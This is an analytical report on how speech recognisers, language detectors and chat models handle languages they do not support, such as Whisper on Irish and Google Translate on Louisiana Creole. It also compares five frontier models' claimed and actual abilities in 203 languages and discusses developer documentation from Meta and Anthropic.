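The transcript is correct Welsh apart from a missing apostrophe. Whisper gave no error message, and someone who knew neither Welsh nor Irish could easily mistake the transcript for Irish.

Most of Whisper's other output for the Irish recordings was fluent English. The table shows the results for five of the systems. The share of correct words is the proportion of spoken words that a system neither got wrong nor left out.

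| System | Common Voice: WER | Common Voice: words correct | FLEURS: WER | FLEURS: words correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 22.2% | 79.4% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| Omnilingual ASR 7B | 30.6% | 71.8% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 106.0% | 14.0% | 102.8% | 17.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 125.6% | 7.5% | 217.8% | 5.9% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 225.6% | 3.2% | 587.6% | 3.7% |

All four Whisper models that Raj and Conway tested had a WER above 100% on both test sets. A blank transcript would have done better, with a WER of 100% because every word would be missing. Large-v3 got only 6% to 8% of the words right, and some of these matches may be accidental. Irish and English share the spellings of several very common words, such as *a*, *an*, *is* and *do*, so an English sentence can match parts of an Irish one by chance.

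Azure, Microsoft's commercial speech service, has an Irish setting but performs poorly. It got almost four in five words right on Common Voice but fewer than half on FLEURS, which is too few for a clinic or a court. From Common Voice to FLEURS, wrong words rose only from 15.8% to 21.5%, while missing words rose from 4.8% to 32.5%. Raj and Conway suspect that the missing words are caused by the component that detects when someone is speaking, which Microsoft may have tuned for short clips. If they are right, adjusting that component would recover many of the missing words. Whisper has no Irish setting, so it has no comparable fix.

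WER alone would not separate the two cases reliably. On FLEURS, Azure scored 57.5%, Whisper large-v2 102.8% and Whisper turbo 587.6%. Azure's score is much closer to large-v2's than large-v2's is to turbo's, although neither Whisper model supports Irish. Above 100%, the figure mostly reflects how much extra text a model generates before it stops. Turbo transcribed one four-word sentence as "to a coward", repeated for 333 tokens. An earlier study that Raj and Conway cite measured 110.4% for large-v3 on FLEURS, about half their own figure, but the difference does not matter to an Irish speaker.

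Some of the sound does carry over into the transcript. One FLEURS sentence describes someone's transfer to Addenbrooke's hospital in Cambridge. Turbo transcribed it as an English sentence about being back at "edinburghs hospital in cambridge". It kept "Cambridge" and turned the hospital's name into another place name, but lost the Irish that connected them. As with "paracetamol" in the clinic example, a shared name can make output look relevant.

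Zolkepli explains that Whisper writes fluent sentences in such cases because the part that produces the transcript is a language model guided by the audio. When the audio provides little information, the model generates text that was common in its training data. Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 recordings of room noise without speech, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. The phrases it typically invents include thanks for watching a video, so the Welsh transcript may have little to do with the Irish greeting.

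Whisper's error rate on Irish rose on both test sets with each newer version, from large-v2 to large-v3 to turbo. OpenAI never added Irish to the list of supported languages.

Omnilingual ASR, a system from Meta that covers over 1,600 languages and can be extended to others with a few examples, had the best result on FLEURS. Volunteers have also adapted older Meta models using the Irish part of Common Voice. The best of these had a WER of 32.4% on Common Voice but 75.8% on FLEURS, so a developer who tested it only on Common Voice would have greatly overestimated its accuracy. Neither test set includes conversation or dialect labels. Everyday Irish speech is probably harder for all of these systems.

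### Louisiana Creole text

Louisiana Creole grew out of contact between French and other languages. It has a few thousand speakers and is critically endangered, but people who want to revive it write it daily on Facebook and Discord. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, a paper from February 2026, tried a sentence of it in Google Translate:

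*Mo sòr fé ègzemp-çila pou montré kofè li marsh pa*

It means "I just made this example to show why it does not work." Google Translate labelled it Bambara, a language of Mali, and translated it as "I'm sure I did example to show coffee li marsh pa". The word *kofè*, which means "why", apparently became "coffee", and the last three words stayed as they were.

The service lets users change the detected language, but only to another that it supports, such as French or Haitian Creole. Louisiana Creole is not an option, so users who notice the wrong label cannot enter the right one. Dent and colleagues report that automatic translation on social media often treats Louisiana Creole as French, which leads to misunderstandings between members of the same group.

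The researchers wrote the sentence themselves to protect real users' privacy, and they tried only one. This single example shows that the label is missing, but not how often Creole text is labeled as Bambara or how bad the translations usually are.

Adding a label would not always be enough. Many detectors, explicitly or in effect, multiply two quantities for each language, namely how well the text fits the language and how common the language is. The second is the *prior*, the probability of the language before the detector has processed any text. Dent and colleagues give an example in which English has a prior of 0.40 and a rare language has a prior of one in a million. A text fits the rare language a hundred times better than it fits English:

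- English: 0.0001 × 0.40 = 0.00004
- Rare language: 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

The odds still favor English by 4,000 to 1. A language with no label has a prior probability of zero, so the system can never choose it, however typical the text is of that language.

The Bambara label is unusual because the two languages are unrelated. Confusing a smaller language with a better-known relative is one of the most common errors in identifying the language of web text, according to *CHALIS* (2026), a test set for difficult cases. Fedorova and colleagues found an example when they investigated why their older detector had labelled 31% of a set of Occitan texts as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. The set included four translations in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language that the detector did not list. The set's compilers had also mislabelled these texts.

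A missing script can have the same effect. The same detector listed Serbian only in Cyrillic, although many Serbian speakers also write in Latin script. When a project used it to sort web pages, half the pages in the Bosnian collection were Serbian in Latin script.

### How detection errors spoil training data

Developers also use language detectors to collect training data. They run a detector over billions of web pages and keep the pages that it assigns to the language they want. For a rare language, even a very accurate detector can produce a collection in which almost all the pages are not in that language.

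Suppose that a crawl contains one billion pages and that one page in a million, or 1,000 in total, is in the rare language. The detector finds all 1,000. It also wrongly accepts 0.1% of the other pages:

0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

For each page in the target language, the detector collects about 1,000 in other languages, which make up 99.9% of the collection. The ratio is even worse if the detector misses some pages in the target language.

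This error rate is realistic. In *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues tested eight widely used detectors on several datasets. GlotLID, the most accurate overall, had an average false-positive rate of 0.1% on 76 languages that seven of the eight detectors cover. Google's CLD3 had the highest, at 1.4%, which would mean 14,000 false pages for each true one. GlotLID's average over 1,351 languages was 0.006%, but that would still mean 60 false pages for each true one. *What Language is This?* (2026), which introduces another detector, also warns that wrong lines can outnumber correct ones in a rare language's training data.

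The average also hides large differences between languages, because the mislabelled pages tend to collect under a few labels, which Fedorova and colleagues call "trash bins". In one large web dataset, Ligurian was a trash bin for text in unlisted languages, computer code and garbled characters. A model trained on the "Ligurian" pages would have learned a mixture of all of these.

Standard tests do not reveal the problem because they contain similar amounts of text in each language. Fedorova and colleagues cite an earlier language detector with a median score of 98% on such a test. When people checked the collections built with it from real web pages, the median share of text in the right language was 5%.

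Whisper's training data contained errors of this kind. According to Fernandes and Choudhary, who cite OpenAI's paper on the model, most of the recordings used to train it to translate Welsh were in English, and a language detector had mislabelled them. OpenAI could find this error because Welsh was on the list and had its own results to check. Mislabelled Irish recordings would be harder to notice.

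Detectors also miss pages that developers need. *KréyoLID* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2025) notes that one recent dataset contains only 49 web pages in Réunion Creole and 100 in Lesser Antillean Creole, although both languages have lively online communities. The paper's alternative starts with a list of words typical of the target language. A program counts these words on each page and discards pages below a set number. It then removes pages with too many words from a second list, such as words typical of spam. Only the remaining pages need slower, more careful checks. This filtering removed at least 99% of the irrelevant pages from a crawl of 2.6 billion pages within a few hours.

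A word list does not require a detector with a label for the language, but someone who knows the language must supply or check the words. Dent and colleagues did not try the method on Louisiana Creole because their comparison datasets contained none.

To build a better test, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked native speakers to label web text in 109 languages and language varieties. They used existing detectors and datasets to find the pages, and some volunteers could label little because these tools had found few pages in their languages. A language without a detector label therefore tends to be missing from the test data as well as the training data.

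A developer choosing between detectors can also overlook missing languages if researchers average scores only over the languages each detector covers. On the web text in *CommonLID*, Google's older CLD2 scored 79.3 out of 100 on the 68 languages it covers, and GlotLID scored 68.6 on the 96 it covers. When the average includes all 109 languages and counts each missing one as zero, GlotLID leads with 60.4 to CLD2's 49.5. Researchers also use GlotLID to check which language a chat model has answered in, and those checks have the same gaps.

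Replacing the detector with a chat model did not help in these tests. GPT-5, a 2025 model, can name any language in its reply, but it scored 70.3 on 1,351 languages, while GlotLID scored 90.0.

### An "unknown language" answer

A developer can add an "unknown" label so that the listed languages no longer have to share all of the probability. But the label needs training examples, and unlisted languages have little in common with each other. Fedorova and colleagues gave their new detector a label for text that is not in any language, such as code or garbled characters. It reduces the noise that ends up under language labels, but it does not identify unlisted languages.

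The label also causes problems for speakers of listed languages. Researchers who examined errors in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian found that the detector often gave it to colloquial text with long, unpunctuated sentences. The texts were transcripts of parliamentary debates, and the detector would probably mislabel informal messages more often. A service that refused text with this label would turn away people who write the way they speak, even though it supports their language.

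For speech, the closest equivalent is to train a recogniser to write nothing. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added recordings without speech to its training data. It wrote words for only 16.7% of silent recordings, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But it also recognised only 41.1% of short spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. Some of this loss may come from its specialisation in Malay, which made its results much worse in most other languages.

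Zolkepli reduced this problem by adding spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, so the model had to learn when someone had really said "thank you for watching". The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the silent recordings and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Developers could try the same approach with unlisted languages, by training on speech in many of them and on similar-sounding speech in supported ones. Zolkepli did not test this, and telling Irish from English is a different task from telling speech from silence.

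### Confidence thresholds

A system can use a threshold without adding a new label. It accepts the most probable language only if its probability is above a set value, such as 50%, and otherwise returns no language. But as the softmax example showed, a listed language can easily get a probability of 94% even when the text is in an unlisted language.

Confidence thresholds work least well between closely related languages, where errors are most likely. Fernandes and Choudhary tested whether their detector for Indian languages was more confident about listed languages than about other sounds. Given a random clip in a listed language and a random clip of music or a non-Indian language, the detector is more confident about the listed language about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the second clip is instead in Chhattisgarhi, an unlisted relative of Hindi, this falls to 84%.

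High confidence can even accompany worse output. Yanuka and colleagues tested two systems that transcribe individual speech sounds, using recordings in 43 languages that neither had been trained on. The systems treated each recording as one of their training languages. Teop, a language of Papua New Guinea, was treated as Thai, for example. The systems were less accurate on sounds that the real language has but the assigned one lacks when the assignment was more confident. Their accuracy on these sounds was 5 to 6 percentage points lower in the recordings with the most confident assignments than in those with the least confident ones. Accuracy on sounds that both languages share was no lower. A confidence threshold would therefore have let through the recordings with more errors on the sounds missing from the assigned language.

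The harm to speakers of supported languages depends on how many of them there are. *Spoken Language Identification with Pre-trained Models and Margin Loss* (Fang, He and Jiang, 2026) presents a system that decides whether two recordings are in the same language, even if it has no label for that language. When set so that its two error rates were equal, it judged 16% of different-language pairs to be in the same language and 16% of same-language pairs to be in different ones. The standard system for the task had an error rate of 35%.

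If a helpline's detector had the same 16% error rates and 100 of its 10,000 callers spoke an unsupported language, it would correctly flag 84 of them. It would also wrongly flag 1,584 of the 9,900 callers whose languages the helpline supports. These errors would be unacceptable if the system hung up on flagged callers, but a minor nuisance if it asked them to choose a language.

A stricter rule is to accept a label only when two detectors agree. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with their own detector and GlotLID. On three regional languages of Italy, the rule cut the false-positive rate from about 1% to 0.4%, but it also discarded 45% of the Venetian texts. On Twitter posts in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two detectors never agreed, so the rule rejected every text. Speakers of smaller and more closely related languages lose more of their text to this kind of rule.

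### User correction and local context

The writer of a message nearly always knows what language it is in. Dent and colleagues argue that services should let people name a language even if the service cannot translate it. Google Translate already accepts corrections for supported languages and remembers recent choices, so users would not have to search a menu of 7,000 languages each time. If a user labeled a message as Louisiana Creole, the service could at least turn off automatic translation or show a notice that the language is unsupported.

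Dent and colleagues also propose setting the detector's priors according to where a message appears. Most messages in a Louisiana Creole learning group are in Creole or English, even though Creole is rare worldwide. If the detector gives each language a prior of 0.5, the text in their earlier example goes from 4,000 to 1 in favour of English to 100 to 1 in favour of the rare language. The detector still needs enough text in the rare language to estimate how well a message fits it. They have not tested the proposal, partly because the usual public datasets consist of short texts with no record of where they came from.

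Some older detectors, including CLD2, accepted hints such as the expected language or a website's country code. FastText and CLD3 have no simple way to use them.

These remedies require little from speakers of supported languages beyond answering an occasional extra question. Using location or group membership raises privacy concerns, and some communities may not want a platform to identify their language. Restricting the list of languages too strictly can also cause new errors. If a group's detector allows only Louisiana Creole and English, it will mislabel messages in Haitian Creole, which the service supports. Raising the priors of the expected languages without removing the others avoids this.

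Dent and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle is commercial. Once a platform identifies a language, users may expect it to moderate abuse and enforce its rules in that language, which takes far more work than adding a label. They argue that a company that decides against this should state openly which languages its detector leaves out.

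## What frontier chat models claim and do in 203 languages

Someone choosing a chat model for a language community might ask it which languages it supports. In May 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues tested how reliable the answer is by comparing five models' lists of supported languages with what the models did in 203 languages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B.

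### Twenty ways to ask the same question

The researchers asked each model the question in 20 English wordings, all of which requested a list of languages with their standard codes. Some wordings were direct, and others gave a reason for asking, such as procurement. For every language on every list, the researchers then had the model write a sentence and used the language detector GlotLID to check whether it was in that language.

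| Model | Named in at least one run | Named in all 20 runs | Confirmed in at least one run | Confirmed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 28 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 38 | 140 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 1 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 7 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 | 17 | 9 |

Llama 4 Maverick named between 1 and 183 languages depending on how the question was worded, and English was the only one it named in all 20 runs. Requiring a language to appear in every run is a strict test, since a single run that named only English was enough to rule out every other language. But a deployer who asks only once cannot tell whether the answer is one of the long lists or one of the short ones.

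The lists are unreliable because a model has no record of its training languages to look up, so it generates a list the same way it generates any other text. The three longest totals, 183 to 187, are close to the number of languages with a two-letter code in ISO 639-1, which is about 180. Since the prompts asked for codes, these models may have largely reproduced the standard's list. Qwen's total is low even though *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes Qwen 3.5 as supporting 201 languages, about five times as many as the model listed.

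The results differed again when the researchers asked each model, one language at a time, whether it could write or speak the languages confirmed at least once. GPT-5.4 answered yes for 99.5% of them and Llama for only 64.0%, although both had already written a recognisable sentence in every one. When asked to name the language of a sentence in one of these languages, the models were right 56% to 74% of the time.

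### Wrong answers in place of refusals

The 203 languages are English and 202 others that Meta's translation system NLLB-200 covers. Mukherjee and colleagues used NLLB-200 to translate their prompts, then asked each model to write a short story, hold a conversation with a language learner, translate to and from English, and write Python code from a description. They also tested longer writing, such as an email to a former professor, in 141 of the languages.

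The story and translation prompts included an instruction to reply "unable to perform this task" if the model could not do the task. Even so, refusal rates were usually below 6% and often below 2%. For stories and conversations, only Llama and Qwen refused regularly.

On the coding task, GPT-5.4 wrote valid Python 99.4% of the time, but only 76.0% of its programs passed the tests. Llama's figures were 98.7% and 65.1%. A model can write valid code without understanding the task description, and a user who cannot program would not notice. Some of these failures are ordinary coding errors that would also happen in English.

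The test design partly explains the low refusal rate. The permission to refuse was part of the translated prompt, so a model that could not read the prompt could not read the permission either. The result is realistic for users who write only in their own language, but it does not show that the models would ignore the same instruction in English, the language a deployer would normally use for it.

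In the longer writing task, the models differed most in the languages with the least data. All five wrote in the requested language essentially every time in Joshi and colleagues' class 5, the best-resourced. In class 0, the least-resourced, Gemini did so 89% of the time, Claude 87%, Qwen 77%, GPT-5.4 74% and Llama 70%. Naming more languages was not a sign of ability in rare ones. Gemini had named the fewest and had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 and Llama had each named more than 180 and had the two lowest rates.

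These percentages only measure whether GlotLID recognised the language. A text can get the right label and still be ungrammatical or make no sense.

### What a chrF++ score means

For translation, GPT-5.4 had the best scores of the five models, 35.44 out of English and 45.46 into English, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores use chrF++, which compares a translation with a reference version:

1. A program splits both texts into sequences of one to six letters, ignoring spaces, and into single words and pairs of words.
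2. For each of these eight kinds of sequence, it calculates the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference (*precision*) and the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation (*recall*).
3. It averages each share over the eight kinds, which gives P and R, and combines them with a formula that gives recall more weight:

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

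Suppose the reference is "first day at school" and the translation is "first day of school". The texts share 14 of 16 single letters, but only 4 of 11 six-letter sequences and 1 of 3 word pairs. P and R are both 0.62, so the score is 62, even though the translation is correct. In a longer sentence, one different preposition would lower the score less. A score of 45 could come from a mixture of good translations and useless ones, and does not mean that 45% of the sentences are right.

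A good translation can also score close to zero. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) tested translation from English into 19 Indian languages. Two specialised systems scored 1.0 or less for Manipuri because they wrote it in the Meitei Mayek script, while the reference translation was in Bengali script. But the scores for Bodo reflected a real difference between systems. Google's TranslateGemma got 1.7, and an Indian system about a seventh its size got 45.0.

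Scores for translating into and out of English are hard to compare, because any two English texts share many letters and common words, which raises the scores into English. In one set of tests by Alastruey and colleagues, models scored 20 to 25 when translating into English from languages with almost no data, and only 8 to 14 in the other direction. The gap between GPT-5.4's two scores is about the same size, at ten points, so those scores don't show on their own that it reads these languages better than it writes them.

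The other models' scores are even less clear. Gemini and Llama both scored slightly lower into English than out of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model that Mukherjee and colleagues tested separately, scored 56.79 into English, well above GPT-5.4's score. Differences in how the models formatted their answers may partly explain these results. Claude's reply to one Acehnese prompt identified the language before giving the translation. Extra remarks like this lower precision, and therefore the score, even when the translation is perfect.

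### Asturian and Akan

Some models could translate from languages missing from their own lists. Qwen answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Asturian, a language of northern Spain. It then correctly translated *El fueu siempre ye peligrosu* as "Fire is always dangerous."

Mukherjee and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but the question was about writing and speaking, while the task required only reading. The sentence is also so close to its Spanish equivalent (*El fuego siempre es peligroso*) that Qwen may not have needed any Asturian.

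Claude and Llama both translated a sentence in Akan, a language of Ghana, as "Today is Nin's first day" of, or at, school, although Akan was not among either model's confirmed languages. Spanish cannot explain these results. Akan may still have been on both models' lists, because a language counted as confirmed only if GlotLID gave the model's sentence the expected code. Akan includes Twi, which has its own code, so a good Akan sentence could have failed the check if GlotLID labelled it as Twi. In *GlotLID*, Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023) list such overlaps between a language and its varieties among the main difficulties in building the detector. The same problem may explain why Albanian, a national language with millions of speakers, was missing from Claude's 140 confirmed languages.

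One of the reported contradictions is an error in the test. GPT-5.4 answered "no" about Tagalog, a major language of the Philippines, but the question called the language "Q34057", its database identifier.

These examples are all short, simple sentences chosen by the researchers, so they cannot show how often a model succeeds in languages outside its list. They do show that a model may read an unlisted language well enough for some uses, so a deployer who rejects it because of the list may be rejecting a usable model. For example, a clinic that only needs to sort incoming messages by urgency might not need the model to write Akan.

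### Why reading is easier than writing

A reader can often work out a sentence from a few familiar words and the context, without knowing the exact words, endings and spellings needed to write it.

The difference is clearer in human ratings than in chrF++ scores. Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations from 1 to 5. At about 2.5, most sentences convey their core meaning. The best existing systems averaged 2.69 when translating from lower-resource languages into better-resourced ones, and 1.61 in the opposite direction. The two directions covered different sets of languages, so the comparison is approximate.

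Romansh, a language of Switzerland with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers, has five regional written varieties and a sixth, Rumantsch Grischun, constructed for government and institutional communication. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) tested translation between German and all six. On COMET, a measure trained to imitate human ratings, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 93.3 and 94.3 out of 100 for every variety when translating into German. On BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, it scored 40.9 when translating into Rumantsch Grischun and 14.8 into Sutsilvan, the smallest variety.

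The model often wrote the wrong variety of Romansh. When asked for Sutsilvan, an earlier version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced output that scored 10.0 against the Sutsilvan reference and 27.2 against the Rumantsch Grischun one. Most Romansh text on the web is in Rumantsch Grischun, although many speakers understand it only passively. Vamvas and colleagues suspect that this lack of a single standard matters most for Romansh, but they suggest two other causes that could apply more widely. Knowledge of related languages may help more with reading than with writing, and a language that needs more tokens gives the model more chances to make a mistake when writing.

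Another explanation comes from inside the models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces words. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, used a technique called the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer:

pᵢ = softmax(W · norm(hᵢ))

Here hᵢ is the output of layer i, norm rescales it, and W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result, pᵢ, is the probability each token would have if the model produced its output from that layer.

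The researchers had two models, Aya-23 and Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters, translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. In the middle layers, the correct word often appeared in a language other than the one requested. For example, a model translating the Spanish word for "cat" into Marathi might produce the English word "cat" in a middle layer. English made up 31% of the correct middle-layer answers in Aya-23 and 49% in Llama 3.1, and most of the others were in other large languages. The models switched to the requested language only in about the last four layers.

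Of the words that each model finally got right, more than 90% had already appeared in another language at an earlier layer. This suggests that the models first find the meaning and then translate it into the requested language. Bafna and colleagues measured how often the second step was to blame for a failure:

translation loss proportion = failures with a correct answer at an earlier layer / all failures

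In 65% of language pairs, Aya-23 had the right answer in some language for more than half of the words it failed on. The same was true of Llama 3.1 in 78% of pairs, and its proportion for Spanish to Marathi reached 91%. The second step, converting the answer into the requested language, is short or unnecessary when that language is English, because much of the work in the middle layers is already in English.

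Models can also fail at reading a language. The right answer appeared at some layer of Aya-23 for 85% of Spanish words but only 25% of Telugu words. Improving only the last layers would therefore have helped little with Telugu.

The proportion probably overstates how often translation is the problem, because an earlier answer counts as correct if it matches in any language at any layer, whereas the final answer has to match in one particular language. The study also covers only single words and two fairly small models. The researchers repeated the test in four language pairs with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This model produced the right meaning about as often as the smaller version and was better at putting it into the requested language, but that step still caused a large share of its failures. It is unknown whether the same is true of whole sentences in a model like GPT-5.4.

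### Machine-translated prompts

Some of the prompts in the 203-language experiment had instructions that were not in the language being tested. In the Acehnese translation prompt, the instructions came out in Indonesian, and only the sentence to translate was in Acehnese. In the Bugis prompt, the instructions stayed in English. The models could follow these instructions without any Acehnese or Bugis, which made the task easier. In other languages, a garbled prompt could have made it harder.

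Mukherjee and colleagues automatically scored the quality of all 1,010 translated prompts. The average score was 0.49 in class 0 and 0.82 in class 4. Within the two lowest classes, prompt quality correlated only weakly with how well the models did (0.04 to 0.34), so poor prompts probably do not explain most of the failures. But the scores came from a language model, and nobody has shown that it is accurate in the rarest of these languages.

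A separate check of NLLB-200 found more serious problems in a minority of languages. For *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) used it to translate instructions for text-based games into 142 languages and back into English, then had two other models judge whether the result matched the original. In 18 languages, including 5 of the 20 in class 0, the two models did not both approve at least 85% of the texts. Even this check would miss the Acehnese problem, because instructions that NLLB-200 wrongly put into Indonesian could come back into English perfectly.

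### A detector with its own limits

GlotLID also chooses from a fixed list, but the list includes almost all of the languages in the experiment. To measure its errors, Mukherjee and colleagues ran GlotLID on 2,010 existing texts in 201 languages. It gave the expected code for 81.4% of the texts and no answer for 9.1%. Some of the remaining errors were only differences in how the detector and the test set divide a language into dialects or scripts.

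GlotLID failed to confirm 53 of the 187 languages that GPT-5.4 named. If GlotLID missed languages at the same 18.6% rate as it did with the existing texts, its own errors would account for about 35 of the 53. The real number is uncertain because GPT-5.4 got another chance at a language each time it named that language.

GlotLID recognised 90.0% of the existing texts in class 0 languages, so Gemini's 89% is about the highest score the test could be expected to give. Llama's 70% is clearly below that.

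### The languages nobody tested

The choice of languages is a bigger limitation than the prompts or the detector. NLLB-200 covers only languages with enough text to train a translation system, and developers of chat models can use much of the same text. The 203 languages include some counted twice, once for each script, and make up less than 3% of the world's total. The longer writing task included only 14 of the 2,191 languages in class 0. Most of the languages likely to have a support gap were therefore not tested.

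Results from outside this group are worse. In Meta's tests, described earlier, general chat models wrote at a near-random level beyond the first 300 to 400 languages. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages, nearly all of them outside the 203. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 29.2 on the same kind of letter-and-word score. No model scored both highly and consistently across the languages. Bible translations are among the few texts in these languages that models are likely to have seen in training, so everyday text would probably be harder.

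*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) covered far more languages, with questions about the grammar and other features of more than 2,600. The three models it tested were least accurate about the languages with the fewest digital resources. Answering questions about a language is a different skill from using it, but a model that gets basic facts about the grammar wrong is unlikely to write the language well.

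### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced all five models, and there seem to be no comparable results yet for GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models in the lowest-resource languages. Evidence from the second half of 2026 mostly concerns larger languages, slightly older models or other tasks.

Some results are encouraging. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2 in mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. Scores fell far more for models with downloadable weights. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on translating the text in images, but only among 22 languages. The model scored 67.5 from English into Burmese, not far below its 70.7 for German. Burmese has tens of millions of speakers, so its score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in a language such as Bugis, let alone one outside NLLB-200.

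Other results suggest that large differences between languages remain. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) compared how well five models understood evidence in English and in 16 other languages. The gap was generally wider in languages with fewer resources, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the widest gap overall. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* tested models including Google's open model Gemma 4, which scored 98.9% in the best-resourced languages. In languages with little or no data, all the models scored between 60% and 69%, where guessing would get 50%. Chat versions did worse than the base models they were built from, especially in lower-resource languages.

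Researchers have found it hard to establish whether newer models are better at the rarest languages. *Pterodactyl* (2026), a November paper on using models to judge translations, could not determine whether the newest models handled Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi better than slightly older ones, so its developers entered a version of each kind in a competition to find out. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) describes a test for two Namibian languages, Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, which was still a plan in September.

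Newer models may at least refuse more often when they cannot answer. On a general knowledge test by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not get right, so a model can lower it by admitting that it does not know. The test did not measure whether GPT-6 Astra would admit that it cannot write a language.

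## Llama 4 and Claude: two ways of stating which languages are supported

When asked which languages it supports, a chat model gives a list that changes with the wording of the question, so a deployer might check the developer's documentation instead. Meta names 12 languages for Llama 4 and treats all others as out of scope. Anthropic gives no fixed list for Claude and tells developers to test the languages they need.

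### Meta's twelve languages

A model card is a developer's description of a model's training, test results and intended uses. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces Meta's card for Llama 4, a family of models released in April 2025. The card lists 12 supported languages: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Meta trained the models on 200 languages, but it classes use in any language outside the 12 as "out of scope", along with uses that break the law or its licence.

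As an exception, Meta allows developers to fine-tune Llama 4 (train the finished model further) for another language if they follow the licence and the use policy. They are then responsible for making it safe to use in that language. A clinic that offers its Llama 4 chatbot in Amharic without fine-tuning the model for that language is outside the scope Meta set.

Meta explained what "supported" meant for the previous generation in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama 3 supported eight languages. Meta had also trained it on others, but had not optimised or safety-tuned it for them. The Llama 4 card has very similar terms, so its list probably also shows which languages Meta tuned the model for, not the only ones it can use. Llama 4 may answer fluently in Bengali, but Meta does not vouch for how it handles dangerous requests in that language.

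Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* applies the figure of 12 supported languages to text-to-text applications, so it does not establish whether Llama 4 can read a photographed form in Thai. The model card's multilingual results are also averages, such as 92.3% for Llama 4 Maverick on a set of school maths problems, and an average can hide weak performance in a particular language.

Meta also suggests a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. In it, Meta tells Llama 4 that it speaks the 12 languages, but instructs it to answer in whatever language the user writes in. If a patient writes in Amharic, a model that follows the prompt will answer in Amharic, with no warning that Meta does not support the language.

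*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's October report on a model for home computers, lists about 140 supported languages, 88 with "strong" support and 49 with "usable" support. Muse Glimmer uses Llama 4's tokeniser, so the vocabulary probably wasn't the reason Llama 4's earlier list had only 12 languages.

### Anthropic's open statement

According to Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, Claude takes input and produces output in "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters". Anthropic does not name the languages that "most" excludes, and there could be a great many. The Unicode condition excludes very few written languages, since Unicode includes even the N'Ko and Adlam scripts.

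The statement also sets no standard of quality. With byte fallback, a model can take in any Unicode text and reply without understanding it. Finding that Claude writes nonsense in some language would therefore not disprove the statement.

Anthropic does publish scores for 15 languages on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that exists in 42. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score:

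relative score = 100 × (score in the language / score in English)

The table shows five of the languages. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four models, and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

| Model | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
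| Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

In Spanish, the best and worst models are 1.7 points apart. In Yoruba, which has tens of millions of speakers, mainly in Nigeria, they are 11.5 points apart. A developer who tests a service with Fable and then switches to Haiku to save money would lose little performance in Spanish but a lot in Yoruba. A statement that "Claude" supports Yoruba is therefore incomplete unless it names the model.

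Relative scores also make the difference look smaller than it would to a user. Suppose Haiku answers 90% of the English questions correctly. Its score in Yoruba would then be 0.87 × 90 = 78.3%, so its wrong answers would rise from 10 in 100 to about 22. Anthropic does not give the English scores alongside these percentages, so the real error rates may be higher or lower. Even a model that guessed at random among four options would have a relative score of about 28% if the English score were 90%.

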